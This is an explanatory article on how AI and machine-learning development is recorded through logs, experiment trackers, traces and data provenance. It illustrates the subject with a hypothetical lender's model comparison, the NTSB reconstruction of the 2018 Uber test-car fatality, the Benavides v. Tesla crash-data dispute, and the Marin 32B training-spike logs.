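# Tools for Recording and Documenting How AI Systems Behave During Development

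## What is recorded at each step of building an AI system

Developers build most AI systems today with machine learning. They collect examples, run a training program that adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs fit the examples, and test the result. They then release the model, monitor it in use and eventually replace it with a newer version. No one writes the model's rules by hand, so engineers cannot learn much about its behaviour from source code, the way they might with a payroll program. Most of what developers know about that behaviour comes from the records they keep during this process.

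The simplest record is the log, a time-ordered list of events that a system writes as it runs. A metric is a number that a program records repeatedly during a process. The usual metric in training is the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and developers watch it fall. *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose logging libraries, which mostly write lines of text about events, from tools made for machine learning. One such tool is the experiment tracker, which stores the code version, settings, data version, metrics and results of each training run.

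### From data collection to update

The important document at data collection is the provenance record, which describes where a dataset came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. Trackers can add a digest, a short code computed from the dataset's contents. If the contents change, the digest changes too, even if the dataset's name stays the same.

Training produces the most numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to training by trial and reward, lists four kinds a logger should capture: training progress (such as loss), performance on the task, the state of the data, and the load on the machines. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at chosen points. In an example from MLflow, an open-source tracker, the program saves a checkpoint every ten passes through the data and records which checkpoint and dataset each accuracy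 figure came from. A developer who sees accuracy drop late in training can then load an earlier checkpoint and compare it with the later one.

People who test language models rely on transcripts. A transcript is the readable record of a model's single attempt at a task: the instructions it received, its messages, its calls to tools such as web search, and what the tools returned.

Once people use the system, engineers follow its work through traces. A trace is the linked record of one task, and a span is one operation within it, such as a single model call. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for these records, gives the example in *Traces* of a program that greets a user. One span covers the whole job and two more cover its parts. All three spans carry the same trace identifier, and the two for the parts also carry the identifier of the span above them, so software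 can reconstruct how the spans are nested even when they come from different machines.

| Step | Main record | Usual tool | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Provenance record, dataset version | Data Version Control or a similar program | Developer |
| Training | Metrics, settings, checkpoints | Experiment tracker | Developer |
| Testing | Transcripts, scores | Testing software, tracker | Developer, sometimes outside testers; customers see selected scores |
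| Release | Approval; model card or system card (reports on a model's tests and limits) | Model registry, a catalogue of versions; published document | Developer for the approval, everyone for a published card |
| Use | Logs, traces | Tracing software | Whoever runs the system, developer or customer |
| Update | Change log, comparison of versions | Model registry, tracker | Developer; customers see release notes |

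Regulators have no column because they seldom have ongoing access to these records. They rely on what developers publish and what they can demand, and EU law now requires developers of some systems to keep logs and technical files. Developers have reasons to keep other records private. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns that detailed development records may expose proprietary techniques. Trackers also let developers restrict access. For example, in 2026 MLflow added a setting that lets an administrator show a reviewer an experiment but not its traces.

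### A run record for a loan-scoring model

A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a model of several hundred small decision trees that together estimate the chance that a borrower will default. In June the lender replaces version 7 with version 8. A broker soon complains that the lender is rejecting self-employed clients it would have accepted under version 7. The lender's tracker holds these two records.

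| Field | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Run started | 9 March 2026, 10:14 | 2 June 2026, 16:40 |
| Training code version | a41f9c2 | a41f9c2 |
| Dataset and digest | loans-clean, 9be07d | loans-clean, 4c71e8 |
| Past loans in training data | 48,210 | 45,902 |
| Number of trees | 300 | 400 |
| Random seed | 17 | 17 |
| Reject if estimated risk exceeds | 12% | 12% |
| Ranking accuracy on 10,000 test loans | 0.781 | 0.784 |
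| Test loans rejected | 1,410 | 1,450 |
| Approved by | Head of credit risk, 12 March | Head of credit risk, 5 June |

The random seed is the number that determines the random parts of training. Ranking accuracy is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a borrower who defaulted than to one who repaid.

Versions 7 and 8 have almost the same averages, but when an analyst runs both saved models on the 10,000 test loans, they disagree on 620 of them. Version 7 alone rejects 290, and version 8 alone rejects 330. The record shows that both versions used the same code, seed and cut-off, which leaves the number of trees and the data as possible causes. The dataset has the same name in both records, but its digest differs and 2,308 loans are missing from the later copy.

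Two more training runs test the two changes separately. The model trained with 400 trees and the old data disagrees with version 7 on 38 loans, while the model trained with 300 trees and the new data disagrees on 590, so the new data caused most of the disagreement. According to the provenance record, someone added a cleaning step in May that drops every loan with an empty "employer" field, which most self-employed borrowers had left blank. The cleaning step was in a separate script, so the training code's version did not change.

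The analyst needed the old dataset and the seed to rerun anything so cleanly. Training the same model twice can give different results by chance alone, and researchers who cannot remove that variation have to measure it. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models* (2024) used fifteen training runs per model for this purpose. One respondent in NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), a US government report, proposed the sensible minimum of keeping everything needed to retrain the model, including the dataset, the settings and the seed. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) says programs should capture these details automatically, because spreadsheets and improvised notes make it hard to tell which configuration produced which result.

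### History of experiment trackers

TensorBoard came out in 2015 with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. It draws charts of loss and accuracy, and researchers still use it widely. But a loss chart doesn't show which code and data produced a model, and by 2018 this was a common complaint. Zaharia and Simeone (2018) reported in *Introducing MLflow* that they heard it repeatedly from customers of Databricks, the data-software company that created MLflow. Facebook, Google and Uber had already built internal platforms for managing machine-learning work, but each depended on its own company's infrastructure. MLflow was free for anyone to use and needed only a few added lines of code. Databricks' *MLflow joins the Linux Foundation to become the open standard* (2020) reported more than 2.5 million downloads a month, two years after launch.

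Weights & Biases, a commercial platform, automated much of the record-keeping. According to *CleanRL* (2021), which describes a set of programs for training game-playing agents, the platform recorded the source code, the settings, the exact command that started the run, the metrics and videos of play. According to *Weights & Biases*, an entry in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques, the platform has no features for labelling data or monitoring a system in production.

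The largest developers also came to depend on such tools. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, a tracker whose makers had worked with OpenAI's researchers on comparing thousands of runs (OpenAI, 2025). Niedźwiedź (2025) announced in *We are joining OpenAI* that Neptune would close its external services within months, so its other customers had to move.

Trackers in 2026 record what a model does in use as well as how it was trained. Databricks describes a version of MLflow that records the inputs and outputs of each intermediate step when an agent (a model that acts in a loop with tools) handles a request. Microsoft's *MLflow 3 overview* has one type of experiment for traditional models and another for generative AI, which prominently displays prompts, tool calls and token usage (the amount of text processed). MLflow also lets reviewers attach their verdicts to a trace (the record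 of an agent's steps). Its newest release, 3.18.0, compares two versions of an agent one answer at a time, because a better average can hide answers that got worse. The invented lender could have used this kind of comparison in June.

### Recording behaviour and explaining it

The lender's analyst found which change caused the new rejections, but this doesn't explain how version 8 turned one applicant's details into an estimated risk of 13%. Methods such as SHAP values estimate how much each input raised or lowered a score. With a few hundred small trees, a patient analyst could also trace the arithmetic itself. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can trace its computation from end to end in this way.

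Storing more numbers does not by itself explain how a model works. For the study of data bugs, the researchers used Weights & Biases to record the weights in every layer of their models during training, along with the gradients, which are the signals used to correct those weights. They still had to work out what the numbers meant. A model's written reasoning, where a transcript includes it, is also an output, and it may not match the computation behind the answer.

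A log therefore shows a system's inputs and outputs, but seldom why it produced those outputs. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that, for many AI systems, engineers cannot offer an account of the internal mechanism that others would accept as proof of safety, so the case for safety has to rest on tests, statistics and structured argument. All three depend on the quality of the records.

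### Four questions to ask of a record

1. Does it contain the event that matters?
2. Who or what wrote each line?
3. Could someone have altered it?
4. Did someone able to act read it in time?

Records often lack relevant information because nobody chose to capture it. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 open-source projects that showed some concern for privacy, fairness, explainability or security. They classified a sample of 340 logging statements from the code. Of these, 73.2% recorded no metric and were mostly general or debugging messages, 14.1% recorded settings, and 5.0% recorded performance. Measures of fairness between groups were not part of current practice. Private code at a bank may well be better, but the lender's record above has the same gap, with no figure for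 self-employed applicants.

Default settings can also leave gaps in the record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which the project has since moved to a separate repository, recommends that software leave out a model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are bulky and often sensitive. A trace can then show that an agent called a tool at 14:02 but not what it asked the tool to do. The project suggests keeping the full text in separate storage with its own access rules. This is good for privacy, but it helps an investigator only if someone set it up beforehand.

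How far a line in a record can be trusted depends partly on who or what wrote it. MLflow fills in most of its system labels automatically but leaves the descriptive note on a run to its users. If someone at the lender typed the "approved by" line, it is evidence that a person entered a job title, but weaker evidence that the head of credit risk examined anything. Similarly, an agent's summary of its own work calls for more caution than a log that the tool's server wrote. Sample data can also contain errors. In OpenTelemetry's greeting example, one part of the job ends four hours after the whole job does, most likely because of a typing error.

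Many everyday records have little protection against alteration. The minimal logger printed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* appends lines to a plain text file, which anyone with write access can edit. MLflow's registry lets users modify or delete a model's entry. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require stronger logs for safety-relevant functions, with synchronised clocks, verified identities and a way to detect tampering. Engineers call a log tamper-evident if tampering with it can be detected. Records can also disappear, and the respondents NTIA cites disagreed about how long to keep them after a system is retired. One proposed three years and another at least seven.

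A complete and unaltered record is useful only when somebody reads it. The Alan Turing Institute notes that a large project can generate terabytes of logs and other files, and that extracting anything useful from them takes time and expertise. Automatic searches help, but they run on a schedule. MLflow users can set its search for recurring agent failures to run daily or weekly, and a fault that starts just after a weekly check may continue for days before the next one. At the invented lender, the drop from 48,210 loans to 45,902 was already in the record when the head of credit risk approved version 8, but no one asked about it until the broker complained.

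## A test car's fatal decision reconstructed from its logs

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the software on public roads. In the driver's seat was an operator, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car logged what its sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and what it did next, with some entries only a tenth of a second apart.

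The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from this log and other evidence. The board is an independent US agency that investigates accidents and does not assign legal blame.

### The last ten seconds

The car had cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software labelled each object it found as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path. It changed its driving plan only if that path crossed the car's. The table combines the log with video from a camera facing the operator.

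| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | | | Car speeds up as the speed limit rises |
| About 6 | | | | Operator looks down (video) |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
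| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | At 3.6, software plans to slow for a right turn |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
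| About 1 | | | | Operator looks up (video) |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | | Operator brakes |

Two details in early accounts differ from this table. Fortune (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary report, said the system recognized an emergency 1.3 seconds before impact, which the final report corrected to 1.2. The preliminary report also gave "unknown object" as the first label. That was the lidar's first label, but the radar had labelled Herzberg a vehicle 0.4 seconds earlier.

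The car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, though the falling speed is easy to mistake for a response to Herzberg. Because of a short communication delay, it is unclear whether the slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds began before the operator took the wheel.

Uber deliberately programmed the software to hold back its braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was concerned about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. It defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually,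 even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to save Herzberg. Under the limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, a car needs 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum permitted deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Uber's car was already slowing gently, so it might have reached that maximum at about the moment of impact. Most of the useful time had passed before the software registered an emergency, 4.4 seconds after the first detection.

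### Why a new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history, and from a goal based on its label. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

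In a simplified example of the effect, a person walks towards a car's lane at 1.5 metres per second, and the car will reach the crossing point in five seconds. A sensor measures the person's distance from the lane once a second, and the label changes each time.

| Time | Distance from lane | Label | Prediction if history is kept | Prediction if history is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 m | Vehicle | Too early to tell | Continues along its own lane |
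| 1 s | 4.5 m | Other | Enters the car's lane in 3 s | Stays 4.5 m away |
| 2 s | 3.0 m | Bicycle | Enters in 2 s | Continues along its own lane |
| 3 s | 1.5 m | Other | Enters in 1 s | Stays 1.5 m away |
| 4 s | 0 m | Bicycle | In the lane now | In the lane now |

A program needs at least two positions, and the time between them, to calculate speed. With the history, the second measurement gives (6.0 − 4.5) ÷ 1 = 1.5 metres per second towards the lane, and the car has four seconds to brake. Without the history, the software treats every measurement as the first, so it has to rely on the label and detects the danger with one second left.

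In Tempe, the software sometimes kept the same label for two entries in a row, as it did at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds. This gave it a little history to use, but it still predicted that the "bicycle" would travel along the left lane. A person walking at a normal pace covers only about 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the goal attached to the label probably affected the prediction more than such a small sideways movement did.

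The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and that label would have helped only if it had lasted. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company also reran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document to the investigation, Uber said this version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself. Unlike the invented lender's analyst, who changed one thing at a time, Uber tested many changes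 together, so its rerun can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

### Evidence from outside the driving log

Investigators could determine from the log when the car detected Herzberg, which labels and paths the software assigned, how fast the car was going and when the operator took the wheel. To explain why the predictions kept resetting, they also needed to know how the software was designed. Uber had that knowledge, and it supplied the data summary and sensor data playback that investigators used for their timeline. A senior Uber manager and a Volvo adviser were members of the NTSB group that examined the automation.

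Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's motion against modules that Volvo had fitted at the factory. These had recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and their figures were consistent with Uber's. But investigators could not use the modules to check the labels and predicted paths, so they relied on Uber's records for those.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported unusual events, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The cabin video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The camera could not see her phone there. Records that police obtained from streaming services showed that her account had played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which suggests that she was watching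 it when she looked down.

The forward camera's footage also misleadingly makes the crash look almost unavoidable, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer in similar dark clothing, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

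No record shows why the software got the label wrong. The NTSB attributes the error to the lack of a crosswalk in one passage, and in another says only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

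### What Uber could have known beforehand

Uber could have discovered most of these weaknesses without the crash log. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course prepared them for it. Yet the software's possible goals for a pedestrian did not include crossing away from a crosswalk.

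The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's engineers set both to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency, agreed with Volvo on rules for the brakes and left Volvo's system on.

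With that system off and braking delayed, safety depended heavily on the operator. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Uber said the tablet had made reporting simple enough for one person, and the change let it run more cars. But people are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, a problem researchers call automation complacency.

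Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, and the video could have revealed the problem. Managers seldom checked it unless someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, which should have suggested that the problem was common. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator before the crash. On the night of the crash, about 23 minutes before she reached Herzberg, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Someone watching live, or an automatic alert, could have caught this.

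Uber's crash records were less useful as a warning. They listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car. A wrong prediction about a pedestrian who crossed safely would not appear in such a list. Uber also had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

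The company stopped its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two people in it and a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software no longer delayed emergency braking.

### UN recording rules in 2026

Uber chose what its test car recorded, but international rules now set a minimum for what automated vehicles must record if manufacturers want to sell them. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Each vehicle must have a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and keeps it available for oversight, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

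The same rules exist under two treaties, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries in the first treaty accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the second, which has no such arrangement. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the responsible UN working party, quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, expected January 2027.

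These rules contain few numerical tests of driving, so records matter a good deal. The draft required, for example, that the system's driving not cause a collision, but it set no quantitative performance standard, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Authorities will often have to judge a system from its manufacturer's evidence and from what happens on the road.

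According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that follows vehicle regulation, a correction to the draft in April 2026 made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Negotiators amended the recording specifications again before the vote. A window of that length would have covered the whole time that Uber's car was tracking Herzberg, but images of the road would not have shown the changing labels.

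Manufacturers and regulators disagree about how much data to store. Separate UN rules cover event data recorders, which save data such as speed and braking around a crash. For the next version of these recorders, a UN working group chose ten readings per second over two. GlobalAutoRegs notes that industry objected to the burden, while regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents. In Tempe the operator looked up, steered and hit Herzberg within about a second, so a recorder taking two readings per second would have captured very little of it. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from Europe's car-parts suppliers, warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs. In May 2026 the working group was still discussing whether and how to record near misses, which Uber's list of crashes left out.

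### The dispute over data in Benavides v. Tesla

The new UN regulations do not cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human remains responsible for driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. His Model S went through a junction at about 62 mph, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

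Within minutes the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a file with camera video and other data from the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard. For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* how the lawyers eventually got it. In 2024 the lawyers recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. He searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and within minutes found the data marked for deletion, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later acknowledged in court that the file had been on its servers all along.

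The police had been no more successful. In June 2019 the lead investigator, David Riso, took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which is openly hostile to the company, quotes Riso's testimony that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and told him what to write in his request. Uber, by contrast, gave the NTSB a comprehensive dataset.

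Once the data was available, both sides used it. An annotated video of the data shows the car detecting a pedestrian at about 116 feet, roughly 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. Tesla argued that the recording proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The victims' lawyers pointed out that the car never warned him that the road was ending. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million.

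Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay what the other side had spent retrieving it. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when a business group filed a brief supporting the company (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

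Crash data can also be hard to read for someone who has the car. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman describes a memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data going back to the day of purchase. He says the data is in a proprietary format and is very difficult to extract. He advises people involved in a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the computer. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

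## Marin 32B, a language model trained in public

The Marin project trains language models and publishes the records as it goes. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit organisation. In *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) describe it as an "open lab" that shares its training logs along with its code, data and settings.

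In the summer of 2025, the project trained Marin 32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, or weights. Training became unstable partway through, and the public record covers the fixes that failed as well as the one that worked.

### How Marin records an experiment

A Marin experiment starts with an issue, a numbered public discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a researcher states the experiment's goal and the result they expect. The researcher then submits the configuration as code, which others can inspect. During the run, anyone can watch the metrics live on Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a blog post with the team's own account, adds that Marin logs the settings, code versions, datasets, metrics and output files for every step.

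Marin keeps failed and inconclusive experiments on the record. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links each experiment to its issue and charts, often with a one-line conclusion. For three tests of specially formatted text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site, the conclusion is "No major improvement compared to control." Most laboratories would not publish a result like that, and other researchers might then waste money repeating the test. However, several entries have no conclusion, so outside readers can see that the experiment took place but not what the team concluded from it.

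Writing down a hypothesis first makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result later. This works best for small experiments with one question. For its first large models, the Marin team instead started with a reasonable recipe, watched the metrics and changed the recipe during training. In its retrospective on the earlier 8-billion-parameter model, the team acknowledges that it had not planned the training phases in advance. For runs like these, the issue records only the starting recipe, and a reader needs the logs to find out what the team did.

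### Loss, gradient norm and update size

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30, and 1% gives 4.61. The training loss is the average over the batch of text the model is currently learning from, and the validation loss is the average over text the team sets aside for checking.

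Each training step uses one batch, which for most of the Marin 32B run contained about 33.6 million tokens. The program calculates a gradient for every weight, which is how quickly the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The gradient norm combines these 32 billion numbers into one by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root of the total. With only two weights and gradients of 3 and 4, the norm would be 5.

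A part of the program called the optimiser then turns the gradients into an update, the change to the weights. Engineers measure the size of the update in the same way as the gradient norm. Marin used an optimiser called AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been lately. If a weight's gradients have been tiny for a long time, even a modest gradient can therefore produce a large update.

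### Meta's logbook for OPT-175B

Engineers had dealt with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) in public before. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, together with the logbook its engineers kept during training. They used 992 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, and hardware failures alone led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months.

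The loss also diverged several times, meaning that it climbed and did not come back down. Meta's engineers would then return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate, which controls how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. To choose the checkpoint, they also looked at other curves, such as the size of the signals in the model's last layer, which tended to shoot up when the loss diverged. At one point they tried a simpler optimiser, saw progress stall and switched back.

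The engineers wrote the logbook partly for whoever was taking the next shift, so it contains guesses and reasons that a file of metrics lacks. But outsiders could read it only after training ended, whereas Marin's charts were public during training, when the team could still act on advice.

### The spikes in Marin 32B

Marin 32B was largely a scaled-up version of the project's 8-billion-parameter model. It had more loss spikes than either that model or a trial run with 70 billion parameters. When Liang posted the loss curve, some readers told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable.

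The team carried on because the loss recovered quickly after each spike and was well below the smaller model's loss for the same amount of computation. The second reason was weaker because, as the team acknowledges in its report on the spikes, the two models had trained on different data and the larger one used much larger batches.

Marin's retrospective on the 32B run gives the sequence of events.

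| Step | What the curves showed | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 56,400 | Spikes, each with a quick recovery | Kept training, measured more | More spikes |
| 56,400 | Spikes usually followed a large gradient norm | Lowered the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 | More spikes |
| About 72,200 | Update size jumped before the gradient norm | Limited the update size | More spikes, perhaps milder |
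| About 80,000 | Loss rose and stayed higher | Rebuilt the optimiser's stored history; separately, tried another optimiser | Brief calm, then instability |
| 80,000, restarted | Loss rose briefly, then recovered | Added QK-Norm, a change to the model's design | No more spikes |
| About 190,000 | Training loss shifted, validation loss did not | Went back to step 160,000 with a new data order and cleaner maths data | No more shift |

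The first remedy was tighter gradient clipping, a standard precaution that shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit but keeps its direction. Marin's gradient norm was normally about 0.2, so a limit of 1.0 left a gradient five times the usual size unchanged. Under the new limit of 0.2, the program would multiply a gradient with a norm of 0.8 by a quarter. The tighter limit didn't stop the spikes. A likely reason is that AdamW rescales the gradients after clipping, so limiting them only loosely controls how far the weights move.

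The update size was a better warning sign. The team noticed that it always jumped before the loss did. Wortsman and colleagues had found the same order in 2023 in models trained on images and text. A single oversized update can change the weights so that the model predicts badly, which raises the loss on the following batches.

So the team limited the updates directly. The program kept the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the last 128 update sizes, and shrank any update more than two standard deviations above the average. If the average were 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.1, the limit would be 1.2, and the program would scale an update of 1.5 down to 1.2. Luca Soldaini, a researcher outside the project, suggested skipping such updates altogether, as the team behind OLMo, another open model, had done. Skipped updates appear on Marin's chart as drops to zero.

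The spikes continued after the team began limiting updates. But the limit had been on for less than 2,000 steps when the team accidentally switched it off, from roughly step 74,000 to step 80,000, just as the instability got worse. Someone who saw only the loss curve and knew when the limit was introduced would wrongly conclude that it had failed for almost 8,000 steps in a row. The team reports the mistake in its retrospective and says that it may have contributed to the trouble.

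The run then hit what the team called the "Bad Spike". The spike was small, but afterwards the loss settled at a higher level than before. Engineers pay more attention to whether the loss fully recovers than to the height of a spike, because a loss that stays higher suggests lasting damage to the model. Skipping the training step that triggered the spike did not help.

The team tried two ways of rescuing the run from its checkpoint at step 80,000 without changing the model's design. It first rebuilt the optimiser's stored history, so that the limit on updates would have valid averages to work from. The team nicknamed this "necromancy". The spikes stopped for a few thousand steps, then returned. The team's second approach was to replace AdamW with a newer optimiser, Muon. The loss was lower at first, partly because the learning rate was still rising gradually from a low value, and the small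 steps this produces tend to lower the loss for a while. Later the loss climbed steadily, and the team gave up on the attempt.

This is weak evidence about Muon in general, since the team had not tuned it for a model of this size. Marin's largest model of 2026 uses a variant of Muon.

### Why QK-Norm helped

A change to attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it, finally worked. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key with the current token's query, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%.

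When the scores differ widely, this conversion gives almost the entire share to the highest-scoring token. With two earlier tokens that score 2 and 1, the shares are 73% and 27%. If the queries and keys grow until the scores are 20 and 10, the first token gets 99.995%. A small change in the weights can then shift almost the entire share from one token to another. QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard size before the comparison, so larger numbers in the queries and keys cannot make the scores grow in this way.

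The team added QK-Norm at step 80,000, kept the existing weights and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first because the attention layers had to adapt. It returned to its earlier trend after about 6.5 billion tokens according to the report on the spikes, or about 10 billion according to the retrospective. Those figures equal only 200 to 300 steps, so the learning rate was still low when the loss recovered. This made the early recovery look better than it was, as had happened with Muon.

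The result is convincing because the spikes did not return over the next 80,000 steps, long after the warm-up had ended. The team concluded that the attention layers had caused the instability. That is a reasonable inference from the fix that worked, but it doesn't show that a model of this size needs QK-Norm. The retrospective points out that the developers of Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without it, perhaps because they had tuned their other settings better.

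Researchers at Google DeepMind and the OLMo team had also already reported that the fix, QK-Norm, helps to prevent spikes. Marin's team knew about QK-Norm but had left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and its larger trials had been stable without it. In its retrospective, the team blamed this decision on hubris. Good records helped the team to rule out other remedies, but it could have avoided most of this work by testing QK-Norm first.

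Hardly anyone was available to read the charts, either. According to Google's post, one researcher kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other Marin projects. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) admits that one full-time employee was not enough to look after a training run of this size.

### Faults in the data

The last phase of training is the cooldown, in which developers lower the learning rate and switch to better data. Marin's first attempt at a cooldown ran from step 160,000 to step 192,000. Near step 190,000, the training loss suddenly moved to a different level and stayed there.

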